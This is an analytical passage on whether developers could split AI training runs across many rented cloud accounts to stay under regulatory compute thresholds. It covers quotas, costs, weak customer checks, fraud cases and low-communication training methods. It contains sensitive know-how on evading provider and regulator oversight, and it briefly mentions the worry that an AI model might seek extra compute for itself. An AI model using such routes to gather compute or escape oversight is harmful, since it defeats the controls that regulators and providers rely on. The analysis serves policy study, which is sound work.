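Providers sell idle machines at a discount, as spot, preemptible or low-priority capacity, if the customer agrees to give them back at short notice. Azure gives spot customers at most 30 seconds' notice before it takes a machine back. A training job can survive this by restarting from its last checkpoint, but it loses the work done since then, and a replacement machine may take hours to become available. Spot machines are also subject to quotas. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* describes separate vCPU limits for each family of machines, and Google has its own quotas for preemptible GPUs.

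Azure's machine-learning service is a partial exception. Its default limit is between 100 and 3,000 low-priority cores per region, depending on the subscription, and covers all machine types combined. An Azure server with eight H100s has 96 cores, so the limit would allow a new customer between one and 31 of these servers per region. The customer could get them only if they were idle and Microsoft allowed that type of subscription to use them.

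Reserving machines secures their availability, but the customer still needs approval to use them. AWS counts reserved machines towards the on-demand quota even when they are unused. It also sells short reservations of GPU servers, called Capacity Blocks, but AWS Fundamentals lists the default number per account as zero again. At Google, a customer must have quota for the GPUs before it can commit to paying for a set amount of them. Azure lets the owner of a reservation share it with up to 100 other subscriptions. This is a lawful way to spread one pool of machines over many accounts, but it does not hide the link between them, because the owner pays for whatever the others leave unused.

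A large training run also needs chips that are close together on a fast network and free at the same time. Azure's machine-learning service allows at most 100 servers in a cluster with the fastest type of link, or 800 chips if each server has eight, and it ends any job after 21 days. Customers who want more must ask for an exception. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) reports that getting more than 512 AI chips usually took negotiation with the provider, which often designed the cluster for that one customer. Chips were especially scarce in 2023, so the exact number may be out of date. Customers still have reason to negotiate, because no provider keeps thousands of connected chips idle in case a new customer wants them.

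A new customer can get ordinary servers within minutes and perhaps a few GPU servers within days. Hundreds or thousands of connected chips normally require a contract, which involves talking to the provider's staff, who will want to know what the customer is doing.

### Specialist clouds and marketplaces

A new customer can also try many providers outside the three largest. Specialist GPU clouds rent out mostly AI chips, and marketplaces match customers with people and companies with spare machines. On 3 December 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* had 82 listings from Crusoe Cloud, Hyperstack, Massed Compute, RunPod and Vast.ai, and 53 of them were for spot or "community" machines. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* covers more than 35 providers, including the large ones.

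H100 rental prices vary widely. GPUTable's lowest offer was about 16 cents an hour. In mid-October, the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53, while an index of actual transactions at specialist clouds was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cheapest offers are probably for a few interruptible machines, which are useful to a student, but a developer who needs thousands of chips can't rely on them.

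These companies are the more realistic route for someone who wants many small accounts. There are more than thirty of them, so a developer needs fewer accounts at each, and a customer can often rent one or two servers through a website. They offer scale less often. A price list doesn't show how many machines are free, and two servers from a marketplace may be in different countries, connected only by the public internet, which slows training. A specialist cloud with thousands of connected H100s will usually prefer one long contract to hundreds of small rentals.

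### The arithmetic

Suppose each account obtains one server with eight H100s and trains on it without a break for 90 days. At 40 percent of the H100's peak speed, one account then supplies:

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds × 8 chips ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Reaching 10^23 FLOP takes about 4 such accounts, 10^25 takes about 400, and 10^26 takes about 4,000. At 10^26, the developer would run about 32,500 H100s at once.

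The developer needs thousands of accounts because a new customer gets so little computing power, not because the law requires the accounts to be this small. A developer could stay under a limit of 10^26 FLOP per customer by splitting a run slightly above the limit between two accounts. But each account would have to supply about 16,000 H100s for 90 days, and no provider would provide that many without a negotiated contract.

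At this efficiency, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours. That would cost about $190 million at the transaction price and $250 million at the median advertised price. At the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, it would have cost at least $350 million. Each eight-chip account's bill would be $16,000 to $20,000 a month, which is ordinary for a small company but not for a person trying out a cloud service.

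With 64 H100s per account, the number of accounts needed falls by a factor of eight, to about 50 for 10^25 FLOP and about 500 for 10^26. Each account would pay between $126,000 and $163,000 a month, and most providers would know a customer of that size by name.

The B200 better represents what customers rent today. Its peak is about 2,250 trillion operations per second, 2.3 times the H100's, so eight B200s supply about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the price at $9.52 per GPU-hour on 28 November. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 31 million B200-hours and cost $290 million.

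The table assumes 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed. All figures are rounded, and the H100 costs are ranges from the transaction price to the advertised price.

| Total training compute | Accounts with 8 H100s | Accounts with 64 H100s | Accounts with 8 B200s | Accounts with 64 B200s | Cost on H100s | Cost on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $190,000–250,000 | $290,000 |
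| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 5 | 18 | 2 | $1.9–2.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 400 | 50 | 180 | 22 | $19–25 million | $29 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 | 500 | 1,800 | 220 | $190–250 million | $290 million |

These costs cover only chip time for the final training run. They exclude storage, data transfer, failed runs, staff, and the cost of opening and managing hundreds of accounts.

### What changes the result

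A longer training run needs far fewer accounts. An account with eight H100s supplies almost exactly 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a developer could reach 10^25 in that time with about 100 accounts and 10^26 with about 1,000. The GPU-hours and cost stay the same, but the developer would finish nine months later and would have to keep every account in good standing throughout.

Efficiency affects the number of accounts nearly as much. At 20 percent of peak speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 800 eight-chip accounts, and at 60 percent it takes about 270. A job spread over separately rented machines would probably run at nearer 20 percent, because the machines spend time waiting for each other.

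Using newer chips reduces the number of accounts a job needs but, at current prices, raises its cost. A B200 does 2.3 times the work of an H100 but costs 2.7 to 3.5 times as much to rent.

Better chips also weaken the quotas, because AWS counts vCPUs rather than operations. The 192 vCPUs that once covered two servers with eight A100s each now cover one server with eight B200s. The A100, Nvidia's main training chip before the H100, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so the same quota has gone from about 5,000 trillion operations per second to 18,000 trillion. If providers keep counting this way, a small account will supply more compute with each generation of chips.

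When the newest chips run short, customers turn to older ones, and small customers without contracts are the first to go without. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (정, 2026) reports that the hourly rent for an H100 rose 22 percent in a month, to $3.28, because companies could not get enough of its successors. The specialist cloud Nebius then raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

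The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the weeks before the end of November. The price data are mixed. In the last full week of November, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 but fell for the B300. A lasting surplus would make splitting easier, because providers with empty servers have less reason to turn away an unknown customer. It would also lower the price of a large contract, which is the simpler way to get the same chips.

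Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, but they do not change how many accounts it takes to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose methods improve until a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train takes 10^25. The developer now needs 400 eight-chip accounts instead of 4,000, and the cost falls from about $200 million to about $20 million. But the training run is also well below California's threshold, so the developer has no reason to split it to avoid that threshold. As long as the threshold stays where it is, better methods make splitting easier but less necessary. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, it would move closer to the amounts of compute that small accounts can supply.

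### Thresholds within reach of small accounts

A small research group could pass a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, like the one for biological-sequence models in the revoked US order. Five accounts with one server each would do it in three months for roughly $200,000 to $250,000. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 40 accounts, or a handful of larger ones. No rule now in force sets a threshold at that level, but a future rule for specialised models might.

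The limit in the US remote-access rule, about 760 H100s, is also low. Reaching it takes 95 accounts with eight chips each, or twelve with 64. Getting that many accounts is no real obstacle, so the limit's effect depends on whether the rule adds the accounts together.

It is unclear whether a company could get enough chips through small accounts to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Getting 400 approvals for one server each would be a large administrative project, with a fair chance that some providers would refuse and others would ask questions. Fifty accounts with 64 H100s each would be more manageable. Spread over the 34 providers that advertised H100s in October, they would come to one or two accounts per provider and cost $19 million to $25 million in total. A determined company with that much money could plausibly get the chips, but it would still have to notify the European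 Commission and train one model on machines in dozens of places.

Splitting a job across small accounts becomes impractical at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. Even with 64 H100s per account, the developer would need about 500 accounts, or roughly 15 at each of those 34 providers, and would have to find 32,500 chips that nobody else was using. Renting that many would probably raise the price of the remaining chips. A developer with $200 million to spend could get the same computing from a few large contracts, but the providers would examine the customer closely before committing so much hardware.

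## How providers check new accounts, and how well the checks work

Cloud providers check new customers mainly to protect their income from people who sign up with stolen cards or open one account after another to collect free credit. A developer that splits a training run would probably pay every bill on time, so a check for bad payers would not find it. To catch compute structuring, a provider would also need to know who ultimately owns the customer and which accounts belong together.

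### Signing up with a large provider

Amazon's AWS has two sign-up routes. On the standard one, AWS collects an email address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, then sends a code to the customer's phone. The customer may also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. AWS usually activates the account within minutes but can take up to 24 hours, and it may first email the customer for more information. According to a reply on AWS re:Post, its user forum, a verification team sometimes asks for documents. In India, AWS also requires the card's security code and, with some banks, a one-time password.

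AWS launched the other route in October 2026, at first for a limited number of customers. A customer logs in with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account, confirms an email address with a code and enters contact details. AWS says most new customers no longer have to give a payment method, but it may still ask for one to verify their identity. In that case it holds $1 on the card for three to five days. This is looser than before, as AWS told customers on an older sign-up page that it needed a credit card to secure the account and prevent fraud.

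AWS can afford to loosen the check because a free account can cost it very little. A new customer gets $100 of credit and can earn another $100, and AWS suspends the account after six months or when the credit runs out, whichever comes first. The other large providers limit their losses in a similar way, with a $300 trial at Google Cloud and $200 for 30 days at Microsoft Azure (InfoQ, 2025; Aleinikov, 2026). AWS also has practice environments that need neither an account nor a card, but IT Brief New Zealand reports that each one closes after eight hours and that a user can request only one a week.

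Neither of AWS's published sign-up procedures includes a question about who owns the customer. A company can describe itself as a business, give an office address and pay with a company card without naming any shareholders.

### What providers check later

The checks become stricter as a customer's possible bill grows. A request for AI chips can bring a human reviewer who asks what the machines are for, as the quota procedures described earlier show. Accounts opened through AWS's simpler sign-up route can't buy Capacity Blocks, which are short reservations of GPU servers, until the customer activates what AWS calls advanced features. Activation is free, so this is a small obstacle. Customers also can't pay by invoice or sign an enterprise agreement through the simpler route, according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*. An invoice is a form of credit, and a provider that extends credit has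 good reason to establish which legal entity owes the money.

Providers also score sign-ups and payments for signs of fraud, such as a card from one country and an internet connection from another. If the score is high, the provider may ask for documents or suspend the account. Providers publish little about how the scoring works because the details would help people evade it.

Providers also check customers' names against the Treasury Department's sanctions list, because US companies may not serve anyone on the list or any company that listed parties own by half or more. This check works poorly when a customer gives someone else's name, and it catches companies owned by listed parties only if the provider knows who the owners are. Most developers who might want to avoid a compute threshold are not on a sanctions list anyway.

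A paying customer on AWS's new route can set a monthly spending limit, starting at $20, and AWS pauses the project when spending reaches it. Because the customer chooses the limit and can raise it, it prevents accidental overspending but doesn't restrict anyone who means to spend more.

In 2023, US providers had no general duty to verify their customers' identities (Egan and Heim, 2023), and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have created one. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that providers routinely collected names, addresses and the other basic details needed to open an account. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires more, but it concerns chips in overseas data centres.

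A proper ownership check would require much more information than sign-up does now. Egan and Heim suggest a provider might collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors, along with each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would then compare these with official registers. Egan and Heim expect most companies to have the information ready, because their banks already ask for it.

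Parts of the industry doubt that such checks would achieve much. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, quoted a presidential advisory committee's conclusion that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure by malicious foreign actors. The group had an interest in avoiding the work, but the committee's view deserves some weight. However, the committee was considering hackers, who may need a few servers for a few days and can then abandon the identity they used. A developer training a large model has to keep many accounts open for months, which gives a provider far more time to find out who is behind them. The coalition's stronger objection is that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them.

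The table sets out how much a provider can learn from each check.

| Check | Is the payer real? | Who owns the customer? | Do several accounts belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email code | Hardly | No | Only if an address recurs |
| Phone code | Partly | No | Only if a number recurs |
| Card or bank payment | Largely | No, only who holds the card or account | Only if a payment method recurs |
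| Fraud score | Largely | No | Sometimes, from shared connections or devices |
| Sanctions screening | No | Only if the provider already knows the owners | No |
| Human review of a GPU request | Partly | Sometimes | Only if the reviewer compares requests |
| Credit check for an invoiced contract | Yes | Often | For accounts under the same contract |
| Beneficial-ownership check | Partly | Yes, if the information is true | Yes, if the provider compares owners |

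Nearly all the routine checks are in the upper half of the table, where the ownership column is empty or close to it.

### Accounts that openly belong together

Ordinary companies also use many accounts, so a provider can't treat every customer who does so as a suspect. Separate accounts make one team's mistake less likely to damage another team's work, and they let a company see which project is spending the money. AWS's new route automatically gives each project its own account and groups all of a customer's projects into one organisation under a single management account.

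AWS can connect accounts in the same organisation without an investigation. It already combines their usage when it applies its free allowances (AWS, 2025). If a law required AWS to count each customer's chip-hours, it could add them up across an organisation in a similar way, so splitting use among forty accounts in one organisation would not hide the total from AWS. A customer can take an account out of the shared bill, but the account then needs its own payment method and phone verification, according to AWS's *Why do I receive an error when I try to unlink*.

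Connecting accounts that a customer wants to keep apart is much harder. Providers have some practice at this because they have to enforce limits on free credit. AWS refuses the credit to anyone who has or has had an account, and its older terms also excluded an "entity" that opened several accounts to collect more benefits. To enforce such terms, a provider needs some way to recognise a returning customer. Egan and Heim assume for a similar reason that providers already try to spot one customer posing as several.

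Evidence that accounts are linked is often ambiguous. AWS warns that verification may fail if a phone number already belongs to another account, and recommends that companies with several accounts use a different number for each. An honest company with forty accounts that follows this advice will have forty numbers. Shared details can also make unrelated accounts look linked. Two hundred researchers at one university may connect through the same network and pay through the same finance office while working on unrelated projects.

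A provider that wrongly links accounts loses little if it only refuses a customer $100 in credit, but it would want strong evidence before suspending a company that spends $150,000 a month. Providers might therefore be more cautious about linking large accounts than small ones, although large accounts matter more for a compute threshold.

Even a provider that linked all its own accounts would miss accounts held with other providers. The three largest American providers together had only about two thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo.

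### Specialist clouds, marketplaces and resellers

Specialist GPU clouds have the same reasons to check payment as the large providers, but how strong those reasons are depends on how they charge. A company that bills at the end of the month can lose thousands of dollars to a customer who disappears, while one that takes payment in advance loses almost nothing and has little commercial reason to ask who the customer is. Prepayment is common among smaller GPU clouds and marketplaces, so a customer there can sometimes start a GPU server after fewer checks than a large provider would make. These rentals are usually small, since larger ones normally need a contract.

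In a marketplace, the platform takes payment for machines that others own. An owner may know only that a stranger has rented their machine. The platform can link accounts more easily than an owner can because it sees rentals from many owners, but its only contact with customers may be their payments.

When customers buy through a reseller, the cloud provider knows the reseller and can measure the total computing it buys, while the reseller knows who the users are. If ten accounts with one hidden owner all go through the same reseller, the reseller has the best chance of noticing the connection. If they go through ten resellers, the provider may see ten unrelated business partners. The 2024 proposal would have covered resellers for this reason, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the rule ignored "market realities" about which companies have access to customer information.

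Some intermediaries leave the customer visible to the cloud provider. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, lets its users open a new AWS account from its site with $100 of credit and no payment card. Each user gets a separate AWS account, subject to AWS's usual limits on free accounts, so their usage is not combined with other customers' on Vercel's bill.

### PurpleUrchin: 130,000 accounts for free computing

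The best-documented case of mass sign-up at cloud companies is several years old. In October 2022 the security company Sysdig reported that a group was mining cryptocurrency on free computing from GitHub, Heroku and other services for software developers (Morin, 2022). Miners earn coins by doing enormous numbers of calculations, so a miner who doesn't pay for the computing keeps all the income. Sysdig named the campaign PurpleUrchin and noted that nobody had reported on it before. The companies may already have closed some of the accounts, but outside researchers made the operation public.

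Sysdig first counted more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, another developer service, according to TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 then examined more than 250 gigabytes of data from the crypto-mining group's own systems. Their report, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, puts the total at more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku. Sysdig had found only about 2 percent of them, which is a reason to be careful with any count of fraudulent accounts made without access to a group's own systems.

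The group had been active since August 2019 and kept going after Sysdig reported on it in October 2022. It opened GitHub accounts fastest the next month, at three to five a minute.

Each account provided very little computing. The group used an account until the free time or credit ran out and then moved on to another. Unit 42 does not say how long a typical account lasted. The group also left unpaid bills on some accounts, and the researchers concluded that it had used false or stolen card details. One of the largest bills they found was $190, although they suspected others were higher. At October 2026 transaction prices, $190 would rent a server with eight H100s for less than nine hours.

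The checks failed here at their main task, establishing that there was a real payer. But the companies lost little on any one account because they had limited what a new customer could use.

### The 24,000 accounts at Anthropic

A case from 2026 is closer to compute structuring, because the customers wanted to hide their identities and do a large amount of work through many accounts. In February, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

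None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic competes with them and favours strict export controls, so it is not neutral. OpenAI made a similar complaint, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The developers used services that resell access to American models through large numbers of accounts. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service easily replaced it, so it hardly mattered how long each account lasted. Anthropic has not published those figures.

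DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, with just over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Moonshot's campaign produced 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts of different kinds, which made it harder to see that the accounts were connected. Anthropic identified the company by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign produced about 13 million exchanges. Anthropic noticed it while it was still running and later compared its timing with MiniMax's published product plans.

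Anthropic does not say that a sign-up check identified the owner in any of these cases. It worked out the connections from payments, internet addresses and what the accounts did after they opened. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers on their own platforms and confirmed Anthropic's conclusions.

Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It has also built tools to find coordinated groups of accounts, and it shares technical signs of abuse with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Such sharing could help providers detect training runs split across accounts. The antitrust problem that Egan and Heim foresaw has evidently not prevented all of it.

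### From many accounts to many AI chips

In both cases, someone opened far more than the 4,000 eight-chip accounts needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take only 400 accounts, and it would be unwise to rely on email codes and card checks to stop a determined developer from opening that many.

But the accounts in these cases came with very little computing. The amount behind the 16 million exchanges with Claude can be estimated roughly. Answering a question needs only the forward pass, at about two operations per active parameter for each token. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so suppose that Claude has 100 billion active parameters and that an average exchange has 5,000 tokens:

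2 × 10^11 × 5,000 × 1.6 × 10^7 = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

One account with eight H100s supplies more compute than that in 90 days. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, all 24,000 accounts together would have used less than 2 percent of the European threshold. The developers wanted Claude's answers, not the use of its chips, so they didn't need more compute.

Limits on what a free account can use also do more to prevent someone from training a large model on free credit than any check on who opened the account. Providers either give free accounts no AI chips or require separate approval for them. Without those limits, a group as persistent as PurpleUrchin could, in principle, collect enough credit to train a model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Renting enough H100s for that costs about $19 million at the transaction price. At $200 of credit per account, this would take about 96,000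 accounts, fewer than PurpleUrchin opened.

Each account in a split training run also has to keep its chips for weeks or months, so closures disrupt a developer more than they disrupt other abusers. A miner loses almost nothing when a provider closes an account, and a reseller of model access can send the next question through a different one. If providers closed 5 percent of training accounts each month, a developer with 400 accounts would lose about 20 in the first month, and each replacement would need a new approval for chips that may no longer be available. If a provider notices that accounts are linked, it may close all of them on the same day.

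Unlike the miners, the developer would pay its bills. After a few months of paying bills of $16,000 or more on time, such a customer looks better to a fraud department than most new companies do, and the provider may raise its quota. Anthropic's case is a more relevant warning, since it suggests that hidden owners can keep a large group of accounts running for some time by behaving like customers, even if the provider eventually traces them.

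### AI agents and forged documents

Opening and managing hundreds of accounts takes a lot of work, but AI can now do some of it. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP*, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can open an AWS account from start to finish. But AWS's sign-up instructions describe connecting an AI coding tool after the account exists. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*, reports that agents can now make purchases on AWS Marketplace, and that American customers can buy some products there with just a card and an email address or social login. These purchases are of software, not GPU servers.

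An agent that signs up with its user's login and card creates an account in that user's name. This saves the user time but provides no new identity or payment method, and a request for scarce chips may still go to a human reviewer. A developer with 400 accounts could save considerable time, since paperwork is a large part of the effort. In 2023, Egan and Heim raised the possibility that an AI model might try to obtain more computing power for itself. They wanted checks to confirm that whoever used the computing power was a legitimate legal entity.

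Forged documents are a more direct threat to identity checks. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned banks that criminals were using generative AI to create or alter identity documents, and said banks had been reporting more such cases since 2023. Image generators have improved considerably since then, so a photograph of a passport is now weaker evidence of identity.

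For now this makes little difference to an ordinary cloud sign-up, because AWS usually doesn't ask for a document. It would matter more if providers began establishing ownership from uploaded passports and company papers. A provider can protect itself to some extent by looking the company up in an official register instead of trusting the customer's copy. That would expose an invented company, but a real shell company would be in the register too, and many registers don't show who ultimately controls a company.

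## Whether separately rented machines can train one model

A developer who gets past the account checks has servers in many places that were not designed to work together. The developer can train on one account at a time, passing a checkpoint from each to the next, or on all of them at once. Training on one at a time is technically easy but requires large accounts. Training on all of them at once was impractical until about 2023, but newer training methods have made it work for models of moderate size.

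### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, the chips split each batch of text between them. Each chip calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit its share, and the chips combine these changes into one update before any of them starts the next batch. This cycle is one training step, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of them.

Developers divide the work in four main ways and usually combine several. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different data, so the groups exchange updates once per step. Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer across chips, which then exchange results many times per step. In course slides, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advises keeping those chips in one server. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results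 to one another in sequence. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are parts of the model that each process only some tokens. It puts the experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

The network largely determines which combination works. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a steep drop in speed with distance. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and links between servers in a cluster carry tens. An internet connection between volunteers carries hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. The AI company Imbue describes a fairly ordinary cluster of 4,088 H100s in which every chip had its own 400 Gbit/s connection.

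The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples shows what a slow link does to data parallelism. At two bytes per parameter, one full update is:

100 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 200 GB = 1,600 gigabits

1,600 gigabits ÷ 1 Gbit/s = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Training this model on 10 trillion tokens took 2,000 H100s about 88 days. If each step covers 20 million tokens, the run has 500,000 steps of about 15 seconds each. Adding 27 minutes to every step lengthens the run to about 26 years, with the chips idle 99 percent of the time. This is an underestimate, because the usual method of combining updates moves about twice as much data over each link. An eight-chip server in Imbue's cluster could send the same 200 GB in half a second.

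### One job after another

A checkpoint avoids this problem because it crosses the slow link only once per account. For the 100-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint would be about 1.4 terabytes, mostly running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter. Copying it takes about three hours at 1 Gbit/s and less than 20 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. Training then continues much as it would have on the original machines.

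Developers already restart training from checkpoints routinely. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and resumed from a checkpoint after each. Moving to another provider is more work than restarting on the same machines. Imbue describes preparing its cluster by setting up the machines, building the network, finding faulty hardware and diagnosing slow training. A cloud provider does much of this for its customers, but the developer would still need to test each new cluster and copy its data there.

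The harder requirement is the size of each cluster. Using accounts one after another increases the total compute but not the speed, so with eight H100s per account, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about a century. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months because the field keeps advancing, and they estimate that a typical run takes about 100 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 18 months requires about 530 connected H100s at every stage, and reaching it in 100 days requires about 2,900. For 10^26 FLOP, both numbers are ten times higher.

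A sequence of tiny accounts is therefore useless, but a sequence of a few large ones could work. The 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run described earlier would take 2,000 H100s about 176 days. A developer could divide it into four stages of 44 days, each using 3 × 10^24 FLOP at a different provider. Each provider would negotiate a contract for 2,000 chips, which is very different from anonymous self-service rental. This approach would keep the developer below a limit on total compute per customer, but it would not avoid a limit on capacity, such as the one in the US remote-access rule, because every stage needs the same number of chips.

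### How low-communication training works

If the accounts run in parallel, each can be smaller, but their copies of the model must be kept in sync. The best-known method for syncing them over slow links is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) sets out the algorithm.

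All copies start from the same parameters. Each trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of local steps, H, without contacting the others. It then works out how far its parameters have moved, and the system averages these differences across all M copies:

average change = (1/M) × sum of (shared parameters − each copy's parameters)

An outer update applies this average to the shared model. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' updates, because this gave better results than simply averaging the copies. Every copy then takes on the updated shared parameters and begins another H local steps.

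Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments used up to 500 local steps between exchanges, which cut communication about 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. In the 100-billion-parameter example, 500 steps take a little over two hours and the exchange takes 27 minutes, so the chips would compute about 83 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

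The saving was real, but the first models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method to 1.1 billion parameters on four machines on different continents. The machines were connected at 127 to 935 Mbit/s and trained independently for about 67 minutes between exchanges.

To test how the method behaves as models grow, Charles and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight copies that synchronised every 30 steps, and used the results to predict settings for larger models. With eight copies, the loss (the model's prediction error) was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training with two copies and 0.29 percent higher with four. By the study's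 own scaling law, ordinary training with about 6 percent less compute would raise the loss by the same amount, a small increase given the large reduction in network traffic.

They also simulated the bandwidth that a 405-billion-parameter model would need. Ordinary data-parallel training needed 126.5 Gbit/s between sites to keep the chips computing half the time, while DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed 2 Gbit/s. DiLoCo needed about 34 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, so a slow link still leaves them idle for a good deal of the time unless the developer also compresses the updates.

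*DiLoCoX* (2025) combined the two approaches to train a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbit/s network, almost exactly the case calculated above. Training ran 357 times faster than the ordinary method on such a network, with negligible harm to the resulting model.

Google's newest version no longer requires the copies to keep pace with each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the model into 24 fragments and send one at each step while training continues. A central program merges the fragments from whichever copies are ready, so a copy that fails or falls behind doesn't hold up the others. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens, using eight copies, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The paper's comparisons go up to 9 billion parameters.

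*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over such distances. Google owned all the sites and controlled the hardware, network and software, so the result is much stronger evidence for training across a few well-run sites than across hundreds of rented servers.

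### The largest decentralised runs

Several projects have trained models over the public internet on machines with different owners. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers alternated between training for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for about eight. Epoch AI found that INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

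*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs for which figures are available. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Each participant supplied at least eight B200s, the number in one small account in the earlier arithmetic. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Participants synchronised every 30 steps and compressed each update by a factor of 146.

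Participants spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, but the batch size and the length of each round imply that their chips ran at about 22 percent of peak speed. This is close to the 20 percent suggested earlier for separately rented machines.

The reported link speeds of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads are probably too low. Each participant sent one value in 64, using 14 bits for the value and its position, so an update came to about 16 gigabits. Uploading that at 110 Mbit/s takes 143 seconds, and downloading 19 such updates at 500 Mbit/s takes about ten minutes, yet a whole exchange took 70 seconds on average. The numbers fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, or roughly 1 and 4 Gbit/s. Data-centre servers normally have links this fast, though homes rarely do, so the run is still good evidence of what a cloud customer could do.

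Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on an ordinary cluster using slightly more compute, scored 65.5 percent, and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored lower than both. The models learned from different data, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no large loss in performance from training over the internet. Llama 2 dates from 2023, however, so a model that matches it is still far behind current models.

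Decentralised training can also produce a weak model. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, used nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. Its MMLU score of 24.2 percent is about what guessing would give.

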